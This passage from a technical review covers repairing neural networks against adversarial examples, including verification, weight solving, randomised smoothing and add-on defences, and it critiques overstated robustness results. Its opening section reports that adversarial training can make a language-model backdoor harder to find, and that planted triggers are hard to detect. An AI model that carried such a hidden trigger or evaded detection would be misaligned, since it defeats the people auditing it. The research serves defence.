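Random testing can't rule out rare failures either. If a system passes n independent random tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A system that passes 100,000 tests could therefore still fail about 3,000 times in a hundred million uses. This calculation also assumes that later inputs resemble the test inputs, and an attacker would look for inputs that don't.

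Adversarial training can also make a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger better. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports this result from an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues.

If the loop stops because a verifier has proved that no counterexample is left, the property it checks holds for every input in X. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the same reasoning to systems that choose actions, where a loop with a verifier produces a safe system if it terminates.

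The proof covers only the inputs in X. Each repaired digit network was provably robust only to changes of up to 0.03 in 25 training images. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that properties this small have no practical use, and chose them so they could run many experiments.

Verification also becomes very slow as networks grow. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden neurons, yet some searches for the worst counterexample ran out of time. The underlying difficulty, described in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), is that checking whether a ReLU network's outputs stay within a given range for every input in a box is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. Wurm also proves that detecting a planted trigger is harder still, at least for triggers built from a fixed set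 of values. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no practical number of robustness checks would be enough to detect such triggers in general.

Finally, a verifier needs the property written as a mathematical statement about inputs and outputs. "No change of up to 0.03 per pixel alters the label" is easy to write that way. Nobody has a formula for whether a sentence describes an injury to a character, so Ziegler and colleagues had to have people label the examples.

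## Can a network's weights be solved for instead of retrained?

For a linear classifier, a developer can compute robust weights in one step, without attacks or rounds of training. For deep networks, researchers have computed edits that are guaranteed to fix a given list of failures. These guarantees rarely cover a realistic perturbation budget, and new attacks on the same images usually still succeed.

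The loop that Boetius and colleagues study minimises a network's ordinary loss under a list of constraints. Repair by direct computation keeps the constraints but starts from trained weights θ and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies them:

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to s(f(θ + Δ, x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

As before, X is the set of inputs that the property covers, and s is zero or more when the output is acceptable. Keeping Δ small is meant to preserve the network's other behaviour.

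### One solve for a linear classifier

The earlier example had weights w = (1, −1.5), an input x = (0.4, 0.2) with label +1, and a budget of ε = 0.3. The allowed inputs form a square with corners at (0.1, −0.1), (0.1, 0.5), (0.7, −0.1) and (0.7, 0.5). A linear score is always lowest at a corner, so it is enough to require a score of at least 0.13 at all four. If the edit is (a, b), the two corners on the left give the conditions that matter:

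0.1a + 0.5b ≥ 0.78

0.1a − 0.1b ≥ −0.12

The smallest edit in L2 norm that meets both is (+0.3, +1.5). The new weights are (1.3, 0), and the worst score in the square is exactly 0.13. The loop can reach the same weights, but only with a well-chosen step size.

The smallest change depends on the norm. If we minimize the largest change to any single weight, the answer is (+1.3, +1.3), which gives w = (2.3, −0.2).

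The edit also changes answers outside the square. For example, it raises the score at (0.5, 1) from −1 to 0.65. This point is twice (0.25, 0.5), which lies inside the square, and this kind of classifier always gives the two points the same label. If −1 was the right label for (0.5, 1), then no edit can satisfy both requirements. A solver would report that no solution exists, whereas the loop would keep finding mistakes forever.

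With more inputs, there are too many corners to list, but the earlier formula for a linear classifier's worst score covers them all in one condition: w·x − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) ≥ 0.13.

### Why deep networks are harder

In a deep network, weights in different layers multiply each other, so the score is no longer linear in all the weights together. A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input, with many pieces, and the worst input can lie in any of them.

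*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first problem with a tiny network. Its two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) and max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and the larger value determines the label. The input (3, 4) gives 0 and 2, so the network outputs label 2, and the goal is to make it output label 1. If every weight may change, the scores contain products of unknowns, which makes the smallest edit very hard to find.

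They therefore change only one layer. If the input is fixed and the first layer's weights change by w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, the hidden units become max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2). The result is a small network whose inputs are the weight changes. A verifier can search it for an edit no larger than δ, and repeating the search with different values of δ narrows down the smallest edit.

In this example, the smallest edit in the L∞ norm lowers two weights by 2/7. This switches the second unit off and gives both labels a score of zero, which satisfies the requirement that label 1 score at least as high as label 2. But correcting the network at one point does not guarantee correct labels nearby. The edited network still gives label 2 to the input (3, 3.9), for example.

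To repair a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues verify the edited network, add any new counterexamples to the list and solve again. Nobody has proved that this kind of loop must end for deep networks. The searches are also slow, because each point on the list adds another copy of the network to the query. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later extended the approach to edits in several layers.

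### Separating a unit's value from its on-off switch

Changing a weight in a ReLU network changes the value that a unit passes on, and it can also change which inputs activate the unit. Because of the second effect, the output can switch from one linear formula to another as the weight changes.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates the two effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy records which units are on for a given input, and the second computes the answer, using that record to switch its own units on and off. The method edits one layer of the second copy, so the on-off pattern for any given input stays fixed and the output is exactly linear in the edit. Finding the smallest edit is then a linear program, a problem with linear constraints and a linear quantity to minimise, which standard software solves efficiently.

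One of their examples has a single input. The network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5, but should output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. After changes Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ to first-layer weights, the outputs are:

f(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

f(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The edit with the smallest total change is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, which moves the outputs to −0.8 and −0.2.

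The method can also repair a region containing infinitely many inputs. The boundaries between linear pieces depend only on the first copy, so the edit doesn't move them. On each piece, the output reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners, so only the corners need checking. Suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The example network has one kink in that range, at x = 1, so checking 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough. Changing one weight by −0.2 keeps the output within bounds at all three points, and therefore across the whole range.

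If the solver returns an edit, the repaired network is certain to satisfy the property at every listed point or region, and no smaller edit to that layer would. If the solver finds that the constraints conflict, no edit to that layer of the two-copy network can work. The method doesn't involve a loop of attack and retraining. However, the developer has to keep and run both copies, so the result is no longer an ordinary network.

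The guarantee for regions is practical only in one or two dimensions. The expected number of linear pieces grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units and an n-dimensional region. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 hidden units, would have about 90,000 pieces in a two-dimensional slice and more than two trillion in the full five-dimensional input space. The region within an L∞ budget of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee is impractical there.

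### What the linear program repaired

The largest network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, cut down to nine classes. It correctly classified only 18.6% of the 752 photographs they wanted to fix, which were unaltered images that networks often misclassify. The solver fixed all 752 by editing any one of seven layers, proved that two other layers couldn't be used, and ran out of time on the last. The best edit took eight and a half minutes, though trying every layer in turn took just over four hours. That edit lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same 752 images took at least 82 minutes and lowered accuracy by at least 13.4 points. The 752 photographs had no feature in common, so the researchers could not test whether the repair generalised.

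They could test this on handwritten digits obscured by artificial fog. Each constraint covered the whole line of images from a clear digit to its foggy version, so the repair had to work for every density of fog in between. After repairing 100 such lines, they measured accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits and on clear ones:

| Method | Foggy digits | Clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 19.5% | 96.5% | |
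| Linear program, layer 2 | 62.4% | 94.1% | 10 min 56 s |
| Linear program, layer 3 | 65.5% | 90.6% | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 57.2% | 65.1% | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 79.5% | 93.3% | 2 s |

The repair generalised well, but well-tuned fine-tuning generalised better and was faster. Solving for the weights did better when data was scarce. With only ten lines, editing layer 2 gave 50.2% on foggy digits and 95.2% on clear ones, compared with 47.0% and 88.2% for the better fine-tuning run. Solving also doesn't require choosing a learning rate.

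Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices of the region where a safety property should hold. This took 21 seconds, whereas they report that Goldberger and colleagues' method had repaired the same network on only three points after a few days. The edit made the network wrong on none of 5,466 other inputs that it had handled correctly. It also fixed all but 290 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the repaired slices, so the network still violated the property.

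### New attacks on repaired images

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the linear-program method against adversarial examples. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and used the method to repair a VGG19 classifier on 200 of the resulting adversarial examples. The repair fixed all 200, along with 61.4% of other adversarial examples near them. But when they ran AutoAttack on the repaired network, starting from the same 200 images, it fooled the network on every image. The repair also lowered clean accuracy by 50.2 points and took 85 minutes. With 500 images, the method did not finish within the limit of 10,000 seconds.

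One would expect this result from constraining 200 points in a 3,072-dimensional space. The developer could attack the network again, add the new points and solve again, but that would bring back the loop, with a linear program in place of gradient descent.

Chi and colleagues also found far larger side effects on ACAS Xu than Sotoudeh and Thakur had. Averaged over 35 networks, the repaired version gave a different answer from the original on 88.8% of test inputs, so a small edit to the weights can change most of a network's answers. These repairs addressed a different property, and each used 500 isolated counterexamples, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's slices also contained inputs that the network already handled correctly. Constraints on those correct inputs probably account for much of the difference.

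Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, try to limit side effects by editing only a few suspicious weights. For a hidden layer, their method works in four steps:

1. Find a pattern of active and inactive units that most correctly classified images of a class share.
2. Compare it with the units' states on misclassified images of that class, and mark the units that differ.
3. Select the incoming weights that carry more signal on the failures than on the successes.
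4. Solve for changes to those weights that restore the pattern on the failures and keep it on the successes.

A variant edits the last layer and uses the correct label as the constraint. Each solve produces an "expert" for one class, and the method merges the experts or combines their outputs by voting. The solver needed under a minute per expert, but setting up its constraints took 15 to 60 minutes.

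Against FGSM at ε = 0.05, the best repair of a digit classifier raised robust accuracy from 28.4% to 38.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points. On a CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 weights, the gain was 0.34 points in the main results and 1.80 with the best setting in the appendix. Usman and colleagues attacked the images only once, before the repair, so even these small gains were not measured against new attacks on the repaired network. They write that the method gives no formal guarantee.

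Solving for the weights worked much better on a backdoored digit classifier, which classified any image with a white square in the corner as a "7". Accuracy on images with the square rose from 10.4% to 55.9%. A backdoor with one fixed trigger may be easier to remove by editing a few weights than a weakness that an attacker can exploit in many directions.

### A separate patch for every image

Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, does not change the original weights. It trains a small extra network, called a patch, for each image to be repaired. When an input falls within the perturbation budget of that image, the system adds the patch's output to the original network's scores.

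A verifier supplies the training loss. It computes an upper bound on how far any wrong label's score could exceed the right one's anywhere within the budget, and gradient descent adjusts the patch to lower that bound. Once the bound is negative for every wrong label, no adversarial example exists within the budget. If training stalls, the method splits the region in two and bounds each half separately, which gives tighter bounds. PatchPro therefore contains a loop of checking and retraining, but the verifier replaces the attack and only the patch changes.

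On small digit classifiers, this gave a proof for up to 1,000 images at budgets of up to 0.3 per pixel, with no loss of clean accuracy. The largest runs took 12 to 21 minutes. Verifying all of VGG19 or ResNet18, which classify CIFAR-10 images, would take too much computation, so the patches there work on the activations of the second-to-last layer. The method estimates the range of those activations from samples generated by PGD and FGSM attacks. The estimate can miss some activations, so the proof no longer holds for the images themselves. AutoAttack still failed on all 1,000 repaired images. The repair took about an hour and a half.

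This success means less than it seems to, because the system can use a patch only if it detects that the input is close to a stored image, whose label it already has. A program that stored the 1,000 images and returned the stored label for any input within the budget would do equally well.

The more impressive result is for images without their own patches. Chi and colleagues report 93.4% robust accuracy for VGG19 on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, about 20 points above the RobustBench record. For each such image, the system applies all the patches trained for the label that the original network predicts. As they define the method, the network predicts the label from the clean image, and the system then uses the same patches for every altered version of that image.

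A deployed classifier would receive only the attacked image. An ordinary network would usually predict the wrong label for it, and the system would then add patches that support the error. The figures fit this explanation. VGG19's reported robust accuracy is 93.4% at both 4/255 and 8/255, the same as its clean accuracy, and the two also match for ResNet18 and for two larger networks on another dataset. When Chi and colleagues used one patch for all the images, which removes the need to choose, it fixed only 8% to 18% of the known adversarial examples. They acknowledge that the system may choose the wrong patches when the original network misclassifies an input, and suggest detecting attacked inputs first.

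Their comparison with adversarial training also favours PatchPro. In their experiments, TRADES reached only 2.3% to 6.7% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, whereas RobustBench lists it at 53.1% for the larger of their two budgets. The running time of TRADES grew with the number of images to be repaired, which suggests that they trained it on those few images alone.

### Editing activations

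*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) changes the outputs of selected units but not the weights. The method records a network's activations on clean and attacked inputs, then trains a second network to tell the two apart. The units that most influence the second network's decision become candidates for repair, along with units that behave differently under attack. If a candidate is active only under attack, the method sets its output to zero. It moves the other candidates' outputs to a typical value for clean inputs. It keeps an edit if the accuracy gained on attacked inputs exceeds the accuracy lost on clean ones.

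The table shows a digit classifier's accuracy after edits chosen with different attacks. APGD-DLR and Square are two of the attacks in AutoAttack, and SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries.

| Attack used to choose the edits | PGD | APGD-DLR | Square | SPSA | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.5% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 4.1% | 97.7% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 49.6% | 39.3% | 79.7% | 97.0% |
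| APGD-DLR | 6.2% | 62.8% | 56.7% | 9.7% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 72.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 87.5% | 95.9% |

Edits chosen with one attack sometimes greatly improved accuracy under another and sometimes reduced it. The edits chosen with SPSA lowered accuracy under APGD-DLR by 15 points. The unedited network also did much better under APGD-DLR than under PGD, which is odd because APGD-DLR is usually the stronger attack. The attacks may have had different budgets or settings.

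On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, edits chosen with PGD raised accuracy under PGD from 3.1% to 63.3%, while edits chosen with APGD-DLR brought accuracy under APGD-DLR to only 26.3%. Clean accuracy fell by two to three points. This network's activations varied so much that the researchers had to add a detector and apply the edits only to inputs it flagged.

DeepProv offers no formal guarantee. It chooses its edits with a scoring rule that uses adversarial samples made in advance, so it needs attacks but doesn't repeat them after each edit. The gains are therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows which activations the defence will overwrite. Combining DeepProv with adversarial training gave the best results on digits, at 92.1% under PGD compared with 73.4% for adversarial training alone.

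### Solving for weights in larger networks

Recent work has extended repair to language classifiers, although the solver still changes only a small part of the network. Earlier methods with guarantees usually edited a transformer's final layer, which has few weights. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the layer just before it. For a classifier with two labels and 768 activations, the final layer has 1,536 weights, while a square layer before it would have about 590,000.

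The method approximates each sentence's margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score, as a linear function of the weight change. It then solves for a small edit that makes the margin positive on misclassified sentences and keeps it positive on a chosen set of correct ones. The approximation is accurate only for small edits, so the method recomputes it at the new weights and solves again, without new attacks, until all these margins are positive. Some models need a short round of fine-tuning first, because changes to the chosen layer would otherwise barely affect the answer.

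On two text classifiers, WARP corrected the answer to every attacked sentence in the repair set and kept every answer in the protected set. On unseen adversarial sentences, it was up to 18.8 points more accurate than methods based on gradient descent. Fine-tuning the whole layer also corrected every answer in the repair set but generalised worst. The researchers chose their test sentences before the repair, so these results don't show how well the repaired model would resist new attacks made against it.

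WARP also computes a radius within which each repaired answer cannot change. The radius applies to the vector entering the edited layer, after most of the transformer has processed the sentence. Swapping one word could move that vector far outside the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover any particular change to the text.

Proofs about a network's actual inputs remain limited to much smaller models. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) cuts the connection between a hidden unit and an output and proves that a stated property then holds throughout a region. However, its definitions cover only ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

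Another recent approach asks a language model to work out the edit. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model removed all 16 flaws that the audit had detected in small networks, and accuracy on a broad pool of requests was at least 99.995% afterwards. A search of about 20 million further requests per repair found no newly broken decisions in 12 of the 16 cases. Random edits of the same size left an average error of 51% in the flawed regions, so the choice of weights mattered. But ordinary fine-tuning with the networks' original training schedule repaired all 18 networks in the study in about three seconds each.

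## Can a trained classifier be made robust by adding parts to it?

A developer can keep a trained classifier's weights unchanged and add a part, such as a denoiser in front, a new operation between layers or a second network. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, gives even an ordinary classifier a guarantee that no attack can break, but the guarantee covers only small changes to the input and requires a lot of computation per image. Most of the other reported gains shrank or disappeared once attackers took the added part into account. The additions that have held up best were made to networks that had already been adversarially trained.

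### Voting over noisy copies

Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues (2019) with establishing randomised smoothing as a source of guarantees in the L2 norm. The method takes any classifier f, runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added, and outputs the most common label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Every pixel value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change to x with an L2 length below

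R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In the worst case, the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it gives:

| Share of noisy copies with the top label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
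| 60% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 |

An image needs almost unanimous votes to reach the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

The formula for R comes from the most fragile classifier that gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies. This classifier has a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. A push of length d lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With p_A = 99% and σ = 0.25, a push of 0.5 lowers the share to 63%, so label A still wins. The share falls to one half when d = R.

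This argument uses only f's votes, so it holds for a network of any size. The verifiers described earlier must analyse the weights and become impractical beyond small networks. The argument also makes adaptive attacks irrelevant within the radius. RobustBench bans random components, but Croce and colleagues exempt defences with concrete provable guarantees and give Cohen and colleagues' method as the example.

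The guarantee is much weaker in the L∞ norm. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.25 would require fewer than two dissenting votes in a trillion. Doubling σ to 0.5 lowers the required agreement to 99.98%, but the classifier then has to recognise images under very heavy noise.

A developer can't compute p_A exactly and has to estimate it by counting votes. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99.3%, which caps the radius at 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 unanimous copies the cap is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation extends the largest possible radius by only about half.

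### Putting a denoiser in front

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the top label often gets too few votes for a useful radius. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on noisy images, which requires no attacks but changes the weights. Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing (2020) instead puts a separately trained denoiser in front of the frozen classifier. The proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together as f, so it holds even if the denoiser works poorly, though the votes are then less unanimous and the radius is smaller.

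A pretrained diffusion model can also serve as the denoiser, since it was trained to remove known amounts of noise. The developer picks the noise level that matches σ and runs one denoising step on each copy. This requires no further training, but each vote requires running a large image generator as well as the classifier.

Diffusion purification, which uses the same kind of model, adds enough noise to the input to drown out a possible attack, runs the diffusion model backwards over many steps until the image is clean, and classifies the result. It usually does this once or a few times instead of taking thousands of votes, so it has no certificate, and researchers have to measure its robustness by attacking it.

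Those measurements overstated the robustness of diffusion purification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this robustness collapses when the attacker computes the gradient correctly and samples the randomness properly. Earlier evaluations had used approximate gradients, because an exact gradient has to be computed back through every denoising step. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent the collapse. A second team independently confirmed the findings with its own test system, DiffHammer.

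The earlier evaluations had also tested too few random draws. Suppose the system misclassifies an attacked image on 20% of its draws. A test with one draw per image would measure 80% accuracy, but an attacker who can submit the same image ten times would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Voting over many draws fixes this, since the wrong answers would get only about 20% of the votes. Voting fails if a better attack raises the error rate above one half, and correct gradients make such attacks possible.

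### Correcting the input while classifying it

Purification is one of many defences that do extra work on each input after training. Some adjust the input, and others adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a representative selection of defences that run an optimisation for each image, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None was significantly more robust than the same kind of network without the extra step. Some weakened the network they were meant to protect and also made classification slower. The team still considers the approach promising and recommends ways to test it.

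A recent method of this type begins with a weight edit that a developer can solve for exactly. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it can use labels it never had in training. Unmodified CLIP has almost no robustness, and on ImageNet, PGD with a budget of only 1/255 lowers its accuracy from 63.9% to 0.0%.

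The edit plants a harmless backdoor whose trigger is the trace that attacks leave in the activations. Let t be a direction in which attacks tend to move the activations entering some layer, and let y be the output that should signal an attack. The developer wants the smallest change to the layer's weights that turns t into y:

minimise ‖ΔW‖² subject to ΔW t = y

The solution is

ΔW = y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

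This matrix has rank one, so its output depends only on the input's component along one direction and always lies along one fixed direction. For example, if t = (3, 4) and y = (40, 0), the edit is a matrix with the rows (4.8, 6.4) and (0, 0). It maps (3, 4) to (40, 0) and maps (4, −3), which is perpendicular to t, to zero. The edited layer therefore gives the same output as before for any activation with no component along the attack direction.

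Wang and colleagues found t by making PGD attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaging the resulting shifts in activation. They kept only the directions in which clean images have little activation, so that clean images would rarely trigger the signal. They derived y from the phrase "a white teapot", again keeping only directions with little activation from clean images. Other phrases worked equally well. The edit itself takes 2.7 milliseconds.

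The edit only detects attacks. When the signal exceeds a threshold, as it also does for about 5% of clean calibration images, the system changes the image by up to 4/255 per pixel, taking two gradient steps away from its current representation and one towards the representations of clean images. Across 16 datasets, the whole system raised average accuracy under PGD from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. Without the two steps away, robust accuracy was only 22.3%, so the correction matters at least as much as the detector. Processing takes 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and about 57 for a flagged one, compared with 3.37 for plain CLIP.

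Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that avoids the detector. It maximises the classification loss minus β times the amount by which the signal exceeds the threshold. ImageNet accuracy at 1/255 depended on β:

| β | CLIP without the defence | CLIP with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

At β = 0.1, nearly a third of the measured robustness disappeared. The remaining 27.2% is probably still an overestimate. The attack takes ten steps and computes its loss from the edited model's output on the attacked image, without the later correction. A full adaptive attack would include the correction steps in the gradient and average over their random starting point.

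Results at 4/255 support the same conclusion. On six general image datasets, the defended model averaged 57.2% accuracy under PGD and 35.3% under a version of AutoAttack. On two datasets of scenes, it averaged 22.4% and 8.2%. A slower defence, which tunes CLIP's text prompt separately for each image, did better under AutoAttack on three of the four groups of datasets.

### New operations inside a robust network

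Other additions start from a network that adversarial training has already made robust and try to make it slightly more so. MeanSparse inserts an operation next to the activation functions that removes small variations around each feature's average. If a feature averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, the operation replaces any value between 1.7 and 2.3 with 2.0 and leaves other values alone. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to correct answers, but an attacker can use many of them together.

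The operation hardly affects clean accuracy, and it improved the AutoAttack results of several leading networks. But its output is flat within the band, which can mask the gradient. RobustBench also lists results for two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks when the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation for the operation:

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
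|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, current record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, redesigned network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, current leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains turned into losses. Two are small, but the 2.1-point drop on the redesigned network suggests that the operation can make a network easier to attack. The remaining robustness comes from the adversarial training.

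One of the leaderboard's earlier entries of this kind adds a block to a network with 66.6% robust accuracy. The block passes the features through a differential equation designed to bring nearby starting points to the same end point, which should cancel small disturbances. The modified network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks computed on the original network and transferred to the modified one reduced the score to 64.20%, a sign that the modified network's own gradients were misleading. The block did raise clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

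Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, passes on only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy under attack fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators restarted AutoAttack's random search 30 times.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a module, A3, designed to avoid this problem. Every part of its calculation has a usable gradient. A3 computes a scaling factor s between 0 and 1 for each channel and multiplies the channel's activations by 1 − s. During training, it also produces a second version, multiplied by 1 + s. With s = 0.3, an activation of 2 becomes 1.4 in one version and 2.6 in the other. Training rewards the module when the reduced version gives better answers than the amplified one, so it learns to reduce the signals that attacks exploit.

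They trained the module together with the network, inside ordinary adversarial training. The table compares it with some earlier modules on CIFAR-10:

| Added module | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

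A3 gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS, which suppress channels that seem to carry non-robust features, raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. A three-point gain from a small module is useful if it holds up under further testing, although extra training images have added nearly nine points to a single network.

### Mixing a robust network with an accurate one

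MixedNUTS is meant to improve clean accuracy instead. It combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary, more accurate one, without training either one further.

Suppose a mixture gives the robust network's probabilities a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary network's a weight of 0.4. An attacker can probably make the ordinary network put all its probability on one wrong label. If the robust network gives the correct label 90% and that wrong label 5%, the totals are 0.54 and 0.43, and the mixture is still right. If it gives them 70% and 20%, the totals are 0.42 and 0.52, and the mixture is wrong. The mixture therefore works better the more confident the robust network is when it is right. MixedNUTS passes the scores through a nonlinear function before mixing, to make better use of that confidence.

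On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the mixture at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. A robust network of the same design as the one in the mixture, trained with the same amount of synthetic data, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Adding an ordinary network thus raised clean accuracy by about eight points and lowered robust accuracy by less than one. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reaches 95.19% clean accuracy, about two points above comparable robust networks, and its robust accuracy is roughly one point lower than theirs.

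These figures include tests with an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 70.08% to 69.71%. An earlier method from the leaderboard, which trains a third network to set the mixing weights, reaches similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 68.06% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS is probably the most useful addition of this kind, but all the robustness in the mixture still comes from adversarial training, and the system has to run two large networks on every image.

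### DIGN and the problem of testing a noisy network

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report a far larger gain in robustness. They freeze a network trained with TRADES and insert a small trainable function r before each activation, so that max(0, u) becomes max(0, u + r(u)). Each channel has its own r, a tiny network with two hidden layers of eight units. Together these add about 6% to the number of parameters. Every r is initially zero, so inserting them doesn't change the network's output until training begins.

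The new functions then go through adversarial training of their own:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input.
2. Attack the current network with ten steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over four draws of the noise.
3. Update only the new functions, using the TRADES objective.

When classifying an image, the system adds noise once, smooths the image with 50 passes of a filter that blurs flat areas but keeps edges, and gives a single answer without voting. DIGN runs the loop twice, first on the whole network and then on the added functions. It avoids retraining the original weights or collecting more images.

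The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, for a network with about six million parameters. AutoAttack here consists of two gradient attacks. For the noisy models, it averages gradients over several draws of the noise.

| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Original network with noise added in use | | 39.0% |
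| New functions trained without noise | | 45.5% |
| Everything trained together from scratch, with noise | 84.2% | 46.0% |
| DIGN without the filter | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, with the noise switched off in use | 81.9% | 37.4% |
| Full DIGN | 82.3% | 76.1% |

At face value, this small network is more robust than the much larger top model on RobustBench, but it would not qualify for the leaderboard because its outputs are random.

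Ye and colleagues designed their attacks to account for masked gradients. Their attacker knows the whole system and computes exact gradients through it. They also tried an attack that replaces the filter's gradient with a simpler one, which left 75.8% accuracy, and a random search that needs no gradients, which left 75.7%. The random search used up to 100,000 predictions on each image, from 5,000 queries with 20 predictions each.

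However, the protection depends on the noise. With the noise switched off, the trained network is less robust than the one it started from, so the added functions have not moved the decision boundary to a safer place for a fixed input. Without the filter, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 74.9% when the attacker averaged over 5 noise draws per step to 70.3% at 20 draws and 68.7% at 30, and it was still falling. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% at 5 draws to 79.7% at 30.

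Ye and colleagues measured the cosine between gradients from different draws in the unfiltered network. The average was 0.001, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. In a network with noise but no trained functions, the average was 0.43.

Nearly perpendicular gradients can provide real protection. The attacker has to choose one change before the system draws its noise. If the most damaging direction differs with every draw, no single change can exploit many draws.

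But perpendicular gradients also make any damaging direction that does exist hard to find. If an attacker estimates the average gradient μ from K draws, the squared error is V/K, where V is the variance of individual gradients around μ. If the individual gradients have similar lengths, a mean cosine of 0.001 implies that V is about 1,000 times ‖μ‖². With 20 draws, the error would then be about seven times as long as μ. In the network without trained functions, it would be about a quarter of the gradient's length.

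Some of this error cancels out over the many steps of an attack, and the random search provides separate evidence, though it also has to compare noisy scores. An attack that averages over hundreds or thousands of draws per step would be a much better test of whether DIGN removes adversarial examples or just makes them harder to find. So would attacks transferred from the original TRADES network, the kind that exposed the differential-equation block.

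## Can changing a language model's internal representations replace the loop?

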